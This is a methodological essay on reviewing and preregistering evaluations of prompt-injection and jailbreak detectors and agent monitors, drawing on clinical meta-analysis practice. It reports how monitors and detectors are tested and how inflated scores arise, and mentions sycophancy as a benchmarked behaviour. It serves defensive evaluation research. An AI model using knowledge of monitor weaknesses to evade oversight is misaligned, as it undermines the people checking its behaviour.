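A review should take the result of a detector that the study's authors chose before they saw its test score. Reviewers often take the highest score instead, which overstates how well detectors work, and the error is largest for the studies that tried the most models. Many papers don't identify a model chosen in advance, so a review also needs a rule for those papers. The choice of rule determines which question the review answers.

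Suppose three teams each test their detectors on 200 hostile prompts, and every detector has a true recall of 0.80. If the errors are independent, the winner's curse alone produces these results:

| Study | Detectors tested | Expected best recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.816 |
| B | 10 | 0.844 |
| C | 50 | 0.864 |

Pooling the three best scores gives a recall of 0.84, with a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.87, which excludes the true value. With ten studies of each kind, the pooled recall would still be 0.84, but the interval would narrow to about 0.83 to 0.85, making the wrong answer look more certain. Team C's score is almost 5 points higher than team A's only because team C tried 25 times as many detectors, but readers might conclude that its method is better.

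Pooling each study's best score can also produce a false sign of publication bias. The best score is too high by some multiple of its standard error, so it is inflated most in small studies, which is the pattern Egger's test measures. If every study tested ten equally good detectors, the test's slope would be about 1.5 even with no studies missing.

### What clinical reviews do

We have no meta-analysis of attack detectors to examine, so the best examples come from medicine. *Machine learning-based prediction of proximal junctional pathology after adult spinal deformity surgery* (Patel, Nischal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that predict a complication of spinal fusion in which the spine bends or breaks down just above the fused section. The review pooled the results in two ways.

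| | All 22 models | Best model from each study |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The 22 models came from only seven studies. Patel and colleagues planned the second analysis in advance because models tested on the same patients do not provide independent evidence. Taking one model per study reduces the problem, but the model chosen doesn't have to be the best one. Patel and colleagues call the higher figures an "upper bound" and report both sets in the abstract, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

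The extra 12 points of sensitivity come from both better models and better luck, and we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed. Luck could account for a lot because the test groups were small. One study compared five algorithms on 47 patients, of whom 14 had the complication, so one patient with the complication changed the sensitivity by 7 points. But 0.51 isn't a good estimate of what a hospital would get either, because it includes models that their own developers might not recommend and gives more weight to studies with many models.

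The best models' results also agreed more closely with each other. For sensitivity, I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain, fell from 79% to 28%. Dropping the weak models may have caused this, but picking the highest score from each study can also lower I². If ten models are equally good, the highest of their scores varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single model's score, so the best results can look more consistent than the studies are.

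Abdoli, Eini and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Intubation Prediction in Pneumonia Patients*, pooled only the best model from each study, as reported in that study. When a study gave several thresholds, they used the best-performing one. The pooled AUROC was 0.79 and the sensitivity 0.74.

Their review lists some of the lower scores that this choice leaves out. One study from Singapore tested nine algorithms, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.80 and a median of 0.71. The algorithm with the highest AUROC caught only 11% of the patients who needed intubation, while another, with an AUROC of 0.71, caught 96%, so the "best" model depended on the metric. For 28 of the 34 studies, the review lists only one algorithm, and a reader can't tell whether those teams tried others.

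Taking only the best model from each study also distorts comparisons between methods. In the intubation review, logistic regression had a pooled AUROC of 0.85 over nine studies. That figure left out its AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.69 in two other studies, where another algorithm did better. A review of detectors would have the same problem if it compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers using only each paper's best model, because it would include each method's results mainly from papers where that method did well.

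Abdoli and colleagues found no small studies with an AUROC below 0.70 in their funnel plot, although Deeks' test was not significant. They suspect that such studies went unpublished and that the true average is nearer 0.75, or lower. They may be right, but their decision to take the best model and threshold from each study would also contribute to the lack of small studies with low AUROCs.

Pooling only the best result from each study doesn't always raise the estimate much. *Interpreting predictive performance in AI-based CCTA adipose-tissue models* (Kazemian, Vaziri and Hosseini, 2026) discusses a review of models that predict cardiovascular disease from heart scans. The review's pooled AUROC was 0.819 for all 74 evaluations and 0.836 for the best evaluation from each study.

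### What each choice measures

Reviewers in other fields also have to choose among several results from one study. In *Investigation of bias due to selective inclusion of study effect estimates*, Kanukula, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) checked whether reviewers had favoured the more flattering results in 39 nutrition reviews. They ranked each study's eligible results from least to most favourable and rescaled the ranks to run from 0 to 1. For example, the third best of ten results ranks eighth, so its position is (8 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.78. The Potential Bias Index is the average position of the chosen results, with more weight on studies that offer more results to choose from.

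The index averages 0.5 when reviewers choose results at random and equals 1 when they always take the best model's result. The nutrition reviews scored 0.49 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.55), so there was no sign of cherry-picking. When a comparison in those reviews offered a choice, the median number of eligible results was two, while a detector paper may report dozens.

The options give different answers when detectors differ in quality. The table uses the earlier example of 20 detectors tested on 200 hostile prompts. The detectors' true recalls average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

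| Result the review takes | Question it answers | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test score | What is the highest score in the paper? | 87.5% |
| Winner on separate prompts of the same number and kind | How well does the detector that the team would release work? | 83.7% |
| Preregistered primary model | How well does the design that the team backed in advance work? | 80%, or more if the team guessed well |
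| Random or median model | How well does a typical detector from this team work? | 80% |
| All models, in a multilevel analysis | What is the average, and how much do studies and models differ? | 80% |
| All models, rerun on new prompts | How do the detectors compare on the same test? | 80% on average, 83.7% for the old winner |

A review should take the best model's result when the team picked that model using data other than the test set. A buyer wants to know about the detector on offer, and a median that includes the team's failed attempts would understate its recall. In the example, the highest test score overstates the winner's recall by 3.7 points, and the median understates it by 3.7 points. If a paper reports test scores for all 20 detectors and identifies the one that scored highest on the validation prompts, the reviewer should take that detector's test score, even if another detector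 scored higher on the test.

A preregistered primary model also has an unbiased score if the team chose it before seeing the results. Papers often call a model "final", "proposed" or "recommended" without saying when the team chose it. If the team chose it after the test, the label only identifies the model that scored best.

Reviewers can instead set their own rule in advance. Mota Neves and Soares (2026) did this in *AI-Driven Predictive Models of Early Recurrence of HCC After Surgical Resection*, a review of models that predict the return of liver cancer. They gave priority to models tested on an independent group of patients. If a study had several of these, they took the one its authors called final or primary. If it had none, they took the model with the highest score in the internal test. This rule is transparent, and the reviewers couldn't change it to suit a particular study. But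 its last step brings back the problem of selecting the best model, and does so for the studies with the weakest validation. Choosing a model at random or taking the median score would avoid that.

Such rules are rare. Of the 13 nutrition reviews with a protocol or register entry, only one included a rule there for choosing between different analyses of the same data. None of the 39 reviews used random selection or averaging.

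Picking one model at random from each study gives an unbiased result for the typical reported detector, but it discards data, and another reviewer's draw would give a different answer. The median is steadier, but it depends on which models each paper includes. If a paper reports five versions of a new detector with 84% recall each and six old baselines with 70% each, the median is 70%. Reviewers therefore need to decide beforehand whether to count baselines.

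#### Keeping every model

A multilevel analysis avoids the choice by using all the results. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + study effect + model effect + sampling error

The study effect is the same for every model in a study, so ten models from one paper don't count as ten independent papers. Cappello, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for adverse drug reaction prediction*, used this method for 30 models from nine studies and found an average AUROC of 0.841. The simpler method of taking the median model from each study gave nearly the same average, 0.832.

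The multilevel analysis mattered more in the comparison of model types. Models that used data on the proteins a drug acts on seemed to do worse than the others (p = 0.0002), but one study had supplied ten of the 30 models and was responsible for the result. Once the analysis accounted for which models came from the same study, the difference disappeared (p = 0.75).

The method still requires assumptions about how the errors within a study are related, and papers rarely give the information needed to check them. Robust variance estimation reduces the harm from a wrong assumption by calculating the standard error from the differences between whole studies, but it needs a fair number of studies to work well. Cappello and colleagues warn that their model can't make up for having only nine studies.

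None of these rules can use a result that the authors left out. Suppose that teams B and C in the opening example publish only their best scores. The median of one score is that score, so the reviewer has 0.80, 0.844 and 0.864, which average 0.836 instead of 0.841. A random choice or a multilevel analysis would do no better. Rerunning the detectors would remove the luck from the published scores, but the reviewer can rerun only the detectors they can obtain.

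### Should a review pool AUROCs at all?

Gupta, Sileshi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning*, argue that a review usually shouldn't pool results from different classifiers. Classifiers differ in their training data, their design and how their developers tested them, so there is no single "true AUC" to estimate. They make an exception for one model tested on several samples. They also object that an AUROC depends on the sample, and that studies shouldn't be weighted by test-set size.

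A detector's AUROC can depend on which harmless prompts it is tested on. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 when the harmless prompts are ordinary questions and 0.80 when they resemble attacks. On a mixture, its AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the share of each kind of prompt, so it is 0.97 if a tenth of the harmless prompts resemble attacks and about 0.90 if half do. Two papers could report these last two figures for the same detector, and their average would mostly reflect the papers' choice of harmless prompts.

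Gupta and colleagues add that sensitivity and specificity have similar problems because they depend on the threshold. They prefer that reviewers describe each study's data, validation and outcome in a structured way, and give summary figures only for groups of comparable studies.

Kazemian and colleagues accept much of this but reply that AUROCs can still be pooled, as long as readers understand that the result is the mean of an assumed distribution of evaluations and may not describe any particular model in any particular setting. They advise reviewers to state in advance what they want to estimate, to separate internal from external validation, and either to take one prespecified result per dataset or to use a statistical model that accounts for overlap between results from the same dataset.

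The two sides disagree less than it first seems, since both want separate summaries for studies that differ in important ways. The reply is convincing about the statistics, but a correct mean can still be of little use to a buyer. In *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease*, the reviewers averaged each study's models before pooling the studies, and found an AUROC of 0.839 in internal validation. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, ran from 0.56 to 1.00, so a model in a new setting could be anywhere from almost useless to perfect.

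Sometimes the studies also overlap too much to be pooled. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for patients with sepsis, did not pool its results, partly because many studies had used the same two public databases. Papers on detectors also share benchmarks.

Detector research has an advantage over medicine here, because outsiders test the same public detectors on several benchmarks. A review could pool the results for one version of one detector, which is the case that Gupta and colleagues accept. This would also avoid the best-model problem if the reviewer left out the paper that introduced the detector, since the developers may have chosen that version because of its score on their own test.

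### What a risk-of-bias rating catches

Reviewers of clinical prediction models commonly rate each study with PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool. Assessors answer questions about participants, predictors, outcome and analysis with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and then rate the risk of bias in each of these four domains. A study is at high risk if any domain is, and at low risk only if all four are.

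Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, applied PROBAST to the 152 machine-learning studies that they also checked for spin. Researchers had developed 1,429 models in these studies, about nine per study. Andaur Navarro and colleagues assessed only the model that each study's authors recommended or, if they recommended none, the most accurate one. They rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias, most often because of the statistical analysis.

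The question closest to the best-model problem is "Were model overfitting and optimism in model performance accounted for?" The answer was no or probably no for 39% of the developed models, and there was too little information to answer for another 11%. If a team picked its best detector by its score on the test prompts and reported that same score, an assessor should answer no, which would usually put the analysis at high risk of bias.

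But this question didn't apply to external validation, so a team could try 50 models on an outside dataset, report the best, and still pass. None of the 20 questions in that review is about how many models the team compared. A newer version, PROBAST+AI, has 16 questions on how a team developed a model and 18 on how it evaluated the model, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*.

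Rating a study at low risk of bias also doesn't prevent bias from the reviewer's own choices. A paper that reports all 50 of its models and recommends none may deserve that rating, and the bias appears only when a reviewer picks the top score. Abdoli and colleagues rated studies with PROBAST+AI, and when they kept only those at low risk, the pooled AUROC went from 0.79 to 0.78. That small change is weak evidence that the 0.79 is sound, because they had taken the best model from each low-risk study too.

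Ratings also depend on the assessors. Patel and colleagues rated most of their studies as unclear to low risk, but also reported that several models had AUROCs near 1, which they considered biologically implausible and a strong sign of overfitting.

PROBAST's questions about patients and missing medical records don't suit detectors. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, faced the same difficulty in a review of 2,289 studies on routing, which means deciding which part of an AI system should handle an input. They found no standard tool for papers on machine-learning methods and built their own, with six domains:

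- fair baselines
- variation between runs or seeds
- complete reporting of outcomes
- tests that isolate the effect of the method
- leakage
- reproducibility

Their overall rating uses only the baselines, the outcomes and the isolating tests. A review of detectors could use the same structure, but it should also count variation between seeds in the overall rating and add a question about how the authors chose the reported model. Only 25% of the empirical papers in the routing review reported variation across several seeds, so many detector papers might rate poorly on seed variation.

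### A procedure for reviewing safety detectors

The reviewers should first write down the question, such as "What share of prompt injections in tool outputs do released detectors catch at a 1% false-positive rate?" They should also fix the rule for choosing results before they extract any scores. Then they should record every model in each paper, including the ones that lost:

- the numbers of hostile prompts caught and missed, and of harmless prompts flagged and passed
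- the threshold and the data that the authors used to set it
- the benchmark, its version and the type of attack
- the number of designs, seeds and thresholds that the authors tried on the test prompts
- how and when the authors chose their main model, and on which data
- the exact version of the detector, and whether outsiders can run it

Papers will often leave some of this out, so reviewers should ask the authors for it. A table of each model's verdict on each prompt would be the most useful, because reviewers could use it to set aside duplicate prompts, measure how alike the models' errors are and apply the bootstrap correction for picking a winner. Reviewers should also ask how many models the team abandoned, whether it ran other benchmarks, and whether it has a dated plan that names the main model. If the team doesn't reply, the review should record "number of attempts unknown", because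 assuming only one attempt would favour the least open authors.

#### The main analysis

The main analysis should use only scores that the developers could not have raised by choosing on the test prompts. Three kinds qualify:

- a detector that its developers picked on other data
- a primary detector that they named in a dated plan
- a released detector that outsiders tested at a threshold fixed beforehand

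When outsiders test ten detectors, a review should include all ten results. The scores all measure roughly the same thing, how well a finished detector works on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

GuardNet's F1 scores and the Qwen3Guard average would not qualify, though a reviewer could choose one Qwen3Guard mode and use the scores reported for that mode. For MTK, the results for the released seed and the median seed could be very different on some attack families.

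The statistical model used to pool results should estimate recall and the false-positive rate jointly, treat jailbreaks and prompt injections separately, and group results by both paper and benchmark. If few studies qualify, or they have little in common, a table of their results will be more useful than a pooled figure.

Papers belong in a second analysis if their authors used results on the test prompts to choose the main model, or didn't report how they chose it. A multilevel model of all the detectors reported in these papers would show how well a typical detector performs. Pooling these results with those from the first analysis would mix finished detectors with abandoned attempts.

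#### The sensitivity analyses

The reviewers should then repeat the work with different choices.

| Change | What a large shift would suggest |
|---|---|
| Take the best detector from every study | The answer depends heavily on which model the review takes |
| Take the median detector from every study | The same, in the other direction |
| Drop studies that don't say how many models they tried | Undisclosed selection may have raised the scores |
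| Leave out each benchmark in turn | One benchmark accounts for much of the result |
| Assume that some studies are missing, using a selection model | The result depends on unpublished work |

Leaving out one result at a time can't replace leaving out a whole benchmark. In the heart-scan review, one group of 43,884 people supplied two AUROCs, both from training data. Removing either one lowered the pooled AUROC from 0.819 to about 0.80. Kazemian and colleagues point out that because the other one stayed in each time, the analysis can't show how much the whole dataset mattered.

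If enough papers disclose how many detectors they tried, the reviewers can also check whether the number of attempts explains the scores. They calculate the inflation to expect in each study if its detectors were equally good and had independent errors, and fit

best score = a + b × expected inflation

In the opening example, the expected inflation is 0.016, 0.044 and 0.064, and the line gives a = 0.80 and b = 1, which recovers the true recall. Real data would be messier, because correlated errors make b smaller, real differences between detectors make it larger, and teams that try more models may also have more money and skill. A clearly positive b would still be a reason not to compare the studies' best scores directly.

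If the detectors are available, reviewers can run them all on one new set of prompts. This removes differences in benchmark, threshold and judge, as well as the effect of chance on the old scores. Unlike a new clinical trial, it requires only prompts, labels and computing time. Reviewers should publish the result for every detector, not only the best.

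## What does preregistration prevent, and what does it miss?

A team that preregisters a study files a dated plan before it has any results, so it can't quietly pick the most flattering detector, threshold or benchmark afterwards. The plan gives much less protection against a bad test, a programming error, or trial runs that the team never mentions.

Preregistration is common in medicine and psychology. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed it for research on language technology, where it was rarely discussed. In AI safety evaluation it is "virtually non-existent", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), one of the few studies in that field to have used it. Researchers usually file their plans with a website such as OSF (the Open Science Framework) or AsPredicted, which time-stamps the plan and lets them keep it private for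 a while.

### What a detector study can fix in advance

A plan doesn't have to name every value, because a team can also commit to a rule for finding it. Here is what a plan for a prompt-injection detector might contain:

| Choice | Possible commitment |
|---|---|
| Candidate models | Four named designs, one of them marked as the main model |
| Seeds | Seeds 0 to 4, with the average as the result |
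| Network layer | The layer with the best cross-validated AUROC on the training data |
| Threshold | The score that gives a 1% false-positive rate on a named set of real user prompts |
| Test sets | Three benchmarks with version numbers, all to appear in the paper |
| Main metric | Recall at that threshold |
| Judge | One model version, with its exact instructions |
| Exclusions | Exact duplicates and unreadable outputs only |
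| Stopping rule | One test run per seed, whatever the result |

A preregistration needs to specify the judge with particular care. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges that embody different definitions of a successful jailbreak, so a promise to "count successful jailbreaks" leaves the result dependent on which judge is used. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that, where possible, the final judge not be the model that guided the attack. The paper discloses that Qwen3-30B had both roles for two kinds of attack in its own experiments.

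Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, suggest registering in two steps. Before training, the team records its question, the outcome and inputs, how it will build the training and test sets, its metrics, and the older methods it will compare against. The team can check the data for missing values or odd formatting before this step, but it can't examine how the inputs relate to the labels. The second step comes after training and before the test. For a detector, the team would then record the exact trained version and its threshold.

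The first step covers a problem that a held-out test set can't, because a team can leave its test data untouched and still use the validation results to choose an easier question. Hofman and colleagues give an example about predicting how widely people would share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both could publish only the first result.

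They also had machine-learning researchers use their template on a practice problem, and concluded that several might have produced biased estimates without it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from interviews about an exercise and doesn't measure how registration affects published scores.

#### Exploratory claims, confirmatory claims and registered reports

A claim is confirmatory if the team specified the test before seeing the data, and exploratory if the team found the result while looking through the data. Both are useful. Someone who notices that a detector misses attacks hidden in calendar invitations has learned something, but should test the detector on new invitations before reporting a miss rate.

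Most detector research is at least partly exploratory. Liu, for example, discloses running pilot experiments before choosing which hypotheses to pursue. This is a normal way to find a good question, though readers can't tell how many other hypotheses the pilots ruled out.

In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and methods before the results exist, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. A study showing that a new detector did no better than an older one would still be published. This addresses publication bias much more directly than ordinary preregistration, which reveals an unpublished study only if the plan is public and someone looks for it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue for registered reports in language technology. There seem to be none on attack detectors yet, so nobody knows how well the format would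 work there.

### A registered study with 60,112 scored answers

Gringras tested the safety of language models rather than detectors, but had to make many of the choices that detector evaluations require. The study tested whether a model becomes less safe inside a scaffold, which is software that wraps the model in extra steps. One scaffold gave the model simple tools, one added a critic, and one, called map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, directly and through each scaffold, producing 60,112 scored answers.

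The OSF registration included the hypotheses, the scoring and a margin of 2 points, within which Gringras would treat a scaffold as equivalent to no scaffold. The first two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which is statistically significant but inside the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Because Gringras set the margin beforehand, it can't have been widened after the results to make the 0.8-point drop look harmless. A detector study could likewise register in advance how large an improvement over an older detector would matter.

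Preregistration also made failed predictions visible. Gringras predicted that no scaffold would affect scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points.

#### The wrong questions and the wrong scorer

The plan had a serious mistake. One registered benchmark, meant to measure sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), actually contained factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. Gringras noticed after some data collection had begun, registered an addendum with 500 suitable questions, and kept the old ones as a comparison task unrelated to safety. Registering a test with a time stamp shows when someone chose it but doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing.

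The study also departed from a sound part of its plan. The registration specified a language model to judge whether answers were refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword classifier. The two agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Using the keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For instance, it put the share of intermediate steps that leaked information at 39.3%, compared with the language model's 4.4%. For one model's behaviour on borderline questions, a drop of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6.

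Registration didn't prevent this departure, but it let anyone detect it by comparing the earlier version with the plan. The current version uses the registered judge and lists nine ways the study differed from the plan at some point. Some are minor, but others include a different main statistical model, a sixth language model added after registration, and a configuration error that halved the planned length limit for scaffolded answers.

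#### Specification curves

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the researcher's choices. The researcher repeats the analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and plots all the results in order of size.

Gringras listed 29 choices in advance. Even with two options for each, there would be 2^29, or about 537 million, combinations. The registration promised roughly 1,000 to 2,000 analyses. The main curve has 18, from three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers:

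3 × 3 × 2 = 18

Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 analyses. A broader exploratory set of 384 analyses varied nine choices. Of the 256 that included map-reduce, 233 (91%) showed a significant drop.

The critic scaffold's results were less consistent. It slightly lowered safety in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the analyses in the broader curve showed a significant improvement. A researcher could honestly have reported either result alone, and readers would not have known about the other.

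A detector team could make the same kind of plot by varying the seed, layer, threshold rule and judge. But it would still have to choose what to vary, so the list of combinations belongs in the registered plan too. A specification curve also can't reveal an error that affects every analysis in it. While testing commercial agent software, Gringras used a program that counted the pronoun "I" in long answers as a choice of option I. This error created most of a 48-point gap between two products, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. The curve didn't reveal the error, and Gringras found it by reading the raw answers.

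A second registration, for a follow-up experiment, had less effect. It called for new questions, but all 600 questions also appeared in the main dataset, and Gringras didn't run the registered tests. The paper therefore correctly presents those results as descriptive only. Without the registration, readers might have taken them for a confirmation.

### Registered predictions for an agent monitor

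The nearest example for detectors is the study of hijacked agents by Abbasi and colleagues. They registered a plan only for their tests of the released monitor AlignmentCheck. Before calling the monitor, they computed a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can show that a plan is unchanged, but readers also need evidence of when the team recorded it.

The researchers then made five amendments to the preregistration, and hashed each one before analysing any of the monitor's results. Four were practical, such as a new version of the software that ran the model. The fifth addressed a prediction that the monitor would flag fewer failed attacks than a text-based detector trained on the other benchmark. This was impossible because that detector flagged none, so the amendment added a comparison with a detector trained on the same benchmark.

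The predictions formally concerned the monitor running on Llama 3.3 70B. A version running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 served as a comparison.

| Registered prediction | With Llama | With Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks AgentDojo sessions well, and better than every detector trained on AgentDrift | Met | Met |
| Precision is clearly below 0.5 on both benchmarks if 2% of sessions contain attacks | Met | Not met |
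| Flags fewer failed attacks than the text-based detector trained on AgentDrift | Impossible | Impossible |
| Flags fewer failed attacks than the one trained on AgentDojo (amended) | Met, 21% against 31% | Met, 6% against 31% |
| Hiding tool names changes AUROC by less than 0.05 | Not met, fell by 0.091 | Not tested |

The failed predictions are as informative as the correct ones. The last failed prediction shows that the monitor relies on the meaning of tool names more than the researchers expected. But just counting the correct predictions would be misleading, because the list included both the first prediction and its opposite, that the monitor would fail on AgentDojo, and one of the two was likely to come true whatever happened. The useful part of the preregistration was its numerical criteria for each of them.

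Abbasi and colleagues had four internal plans for the detectors they trained themselves, none registered externally. They finished the plan for the cross-benchmark test after they knew its results, and added one clause to the definition of "near chance" at that point. They wrote another plan after an independent reviewer had seen early versions of most analyses. They disclose all this, and describe most of those results as repeat runs of analyses whose rough outcome they already knew.

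Disclosure lets readers weigh the two parts differently. The trained detectors' failure to transfer is still convincing, because AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 are near chance under almost any definition. Finer distinctions deserve more caution. One detector scored 0.797 within AgentDojo, where the rule required 0.80 for "reasonable" detection, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed its label.

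### Plans tied to models that don't exist yet

A registration is easiest to trust when the data can't exist yet. Someone who studies public prompts with a public language model can run everything first and register afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard against this for studies in which a language model labels the data. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the final analysis with the first eligible model released.

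The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common, so the right answer was presumably 0%. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a combination as a "hack" if it produced a false effect of at least 3 points.

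They ran 14 models before registering on March 25, 2026, and six afterwards. Across all 20, most hacks failed on the next model:

| Task | Hacks with a later model to test | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

The confirmatory test used Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after registration. Only one of seven hacks that worked on the previous model still worked on it. When the researchers simulated a cheat who always registered the most promising combination, at least 60% of hacks still failed.

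Many of these hacks were probably luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times about 31% of the time, so it is easy to cross the 53% threshold on the food-diary task by chance. Only two of the 44 hacks on that task reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance with 100 items. Of all usable combinations of model and settings on the task, 24% crossed the threshold, compared with 27% after a hack on the previous model. On the peer-review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the bias carried over there.

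The protocol still has some use, because lucky results are what selective reporting exploits. But the experiment provides less evidence about a bias that many models share, because waiting for a new model would not remove it.

Committing in advance also matters more than using a new model. Five of the 22 combinations of task and settings produced a false effect on Grok 4.20, so a researcher free to try different combinations could have found one. For someone registering on a random day during the study period, the median wait for the next eligible model would have been about ten days. In a separate check with real effects added to the food data, the protocol detected them about as often as retesting on the same model did.

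### Could detectors face later attacks in the same way?

Thomas and colleagues' protocol would apply almost unchanged to the judge in a guardrail study. A team could fix its attacks, guardrails and labelling instructions, then use the first eligible judge released afterwards, so that it couldn't have tuned the instructions to that judge.

To test a detector on later attacks, the team would instead freeze the detector and its threshold, then register a rule for collecting attacks that appear afterward. The rule might include every jailbreak posted to two named collections over the next three months, if a named judge finds that it gets a named model to comply. It would also need a minimum number of attacks and a limit on near-copies, so that one popular template couldn't determine the result. The team should collect new harmless prompts over the same period to check for false alarms.

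No published detector study seems to have combined a registered plan with attacks that did not exist when the plan was registered. *JailbreaksOverTime* comes close by training a classifier on one month of data and testing it on later months. But researchers who already have the later data can choose the starting month or the training method after seeing the results of each.

A detector's recall could fall on later attacks because the attacks are harder or because its earlier score was inflated, so the plan should also include testing an older detector and the team's losing candidates on those attacks. Suppose the winner drops from 90% to 70%, while the others drop from an average of 85% to 68%. The winner fell 20 points and the others 17, so only the 3-point difference suggests that picking the top scorer inflated its earlier result, and with 200 attacks that difference could also be noise.

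New attacks are harder to identify than new language models, which have release dates. An attack may circulate privately for months before anyone posts it. People who write attacks may also test them against well-known detectors, so a popular detector would face attacks that had already beaten it. The team could avoid that by keeping its detector private until the test ends, but it would then learn nothing about how well the detector works against attackers who adapt to it.

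### Objections and replies

Secret pilot runs are the hardest problem for preregistration. A team could test 20 detectors on a public benchmark, register the winner as its "main model", and repeat the test. The score would be as inflated as if the team had registered nothing, by about 5 points in the earlier example of 20 equal detectors and 200 hostile prompts, and the registration would make it look more trustworthy. Asking for a list of pilot runs helps only if the team is honest. Testing on attacks that appear after registration, or on prompts that someone else keeps secret, protects against this inflation even if the team hides its pilot runs.

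A team could also file 20 plans and mention only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. Those measures make this riskier, but plans written differently enough could still pass the duplicate check, and somebody has to search the registry to find the unmentioned plans.

A company can replace or withdraw a model halfway through a study, so detector researchers may object that their field moves too fast for fixed plans. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from an older Gemini model instead of the registered one. A plan can handle much of this with rules for choosing a replacement and for when to drop a model. Thomas and colleagues, for example, agreed to drop any model that gave more than 50% invalid answers. Researchers can record unforeseen changes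 in dated amendments, as in the monitor study. If an amendment comes after the results, the analysis it changes becomes exploratory.

A company with a detector already in service might reasonably worry that attackers will read the plan and learn which threshold or test prompts it uses. This justifies delaying publication of the plan, but not testing without one. The company can publish a hash of the plan before the test and the full plan afterward. Most academic papers reveal far more about a detector than their plan would.

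Vague plans are probably a more common problem than stolen ones. A plan that says "We will evaluate the detector on standard benchmarks using common metrics" rules out almost nothing. A good test, which Thomas and colleagues suggest for their own rule on eligible models, is whether an outsider could apply the rule to any new release. The same test works for rules on thresholds, exclusions and attack collections. Even a precise plan helps only if someone compares it with the paper, and reviewers often have little time to do so.

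*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises broader concerns in the form of a dialogue. Registration might push researchers towards safe, confirmatory studies, or encourage them to register ideas just to claim them. It might also increase publication bias, for example if reviewers came to treat unregistered work as second-rate and rejected useful exploratory findings. Søgaard and colleagues also point out that researchers must be able to reclassify a study as exploratory when it doesn't go as planned.

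In red-teaming, people try to break a system by any means they can think of. Nobody can list in advance the attacks that a creative tester will invent, and a tester who had to follow a list would miss the most important ones. A team can leave the search open-ended and still register the number of testers, their hours, what counts as a success, and a promise to report the total number of attempts. It can then keep the successful attacks unchanged and follow a preregistered plan to measure how often they get past the detector in new runs.

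## What should a detector study report, and who should run the test?

A detector study should report every candidate whose test score its developers saw, how they chose the main one, and each candidate's output on each prompt. Someone else should run the final test, on prompts the developers have never seen. Existing reporting standards cover only part of this, and even an outside test can give inflated scores if developers can submit detectors as often as they like.

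### What existing standards ask for

The most relevant standards come from medicine, because a detector resembles a diagnostic test. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for papers on clinical prediction models to report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) does the same for diagnostic tests that use AI. For evaluations of AI models, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives a long checklist based on 52 earlier papers. It also presents a website that collects published results and shows what information is missing from them.

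| Does it ask for... | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | Evaluation Cards checklist | Evaluation Cards website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of models tried? | No | No | Only whether there were unreported runs on earlier versions | No |
| Results for all of them? | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Result files where possible, and how the team dealt with unreported evaluations | No |
| The threshold rule? | Yes | Yes, and whether the team set it in advance | Yes, if the team set it in advance | No |
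| Departures from the plan? | No | No | Yes, with times and reasons | No |

Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should describe all the steps in building a model, including tuning, for each approach they used. A team that tried 20 designs could read this as covering only the design in the paper. Collins and colleagues disclosed the one departure from their protocol for developing TRIPOD+AI, an extra meeting with patients and the public, but the checklist has no item for reporting such departures.

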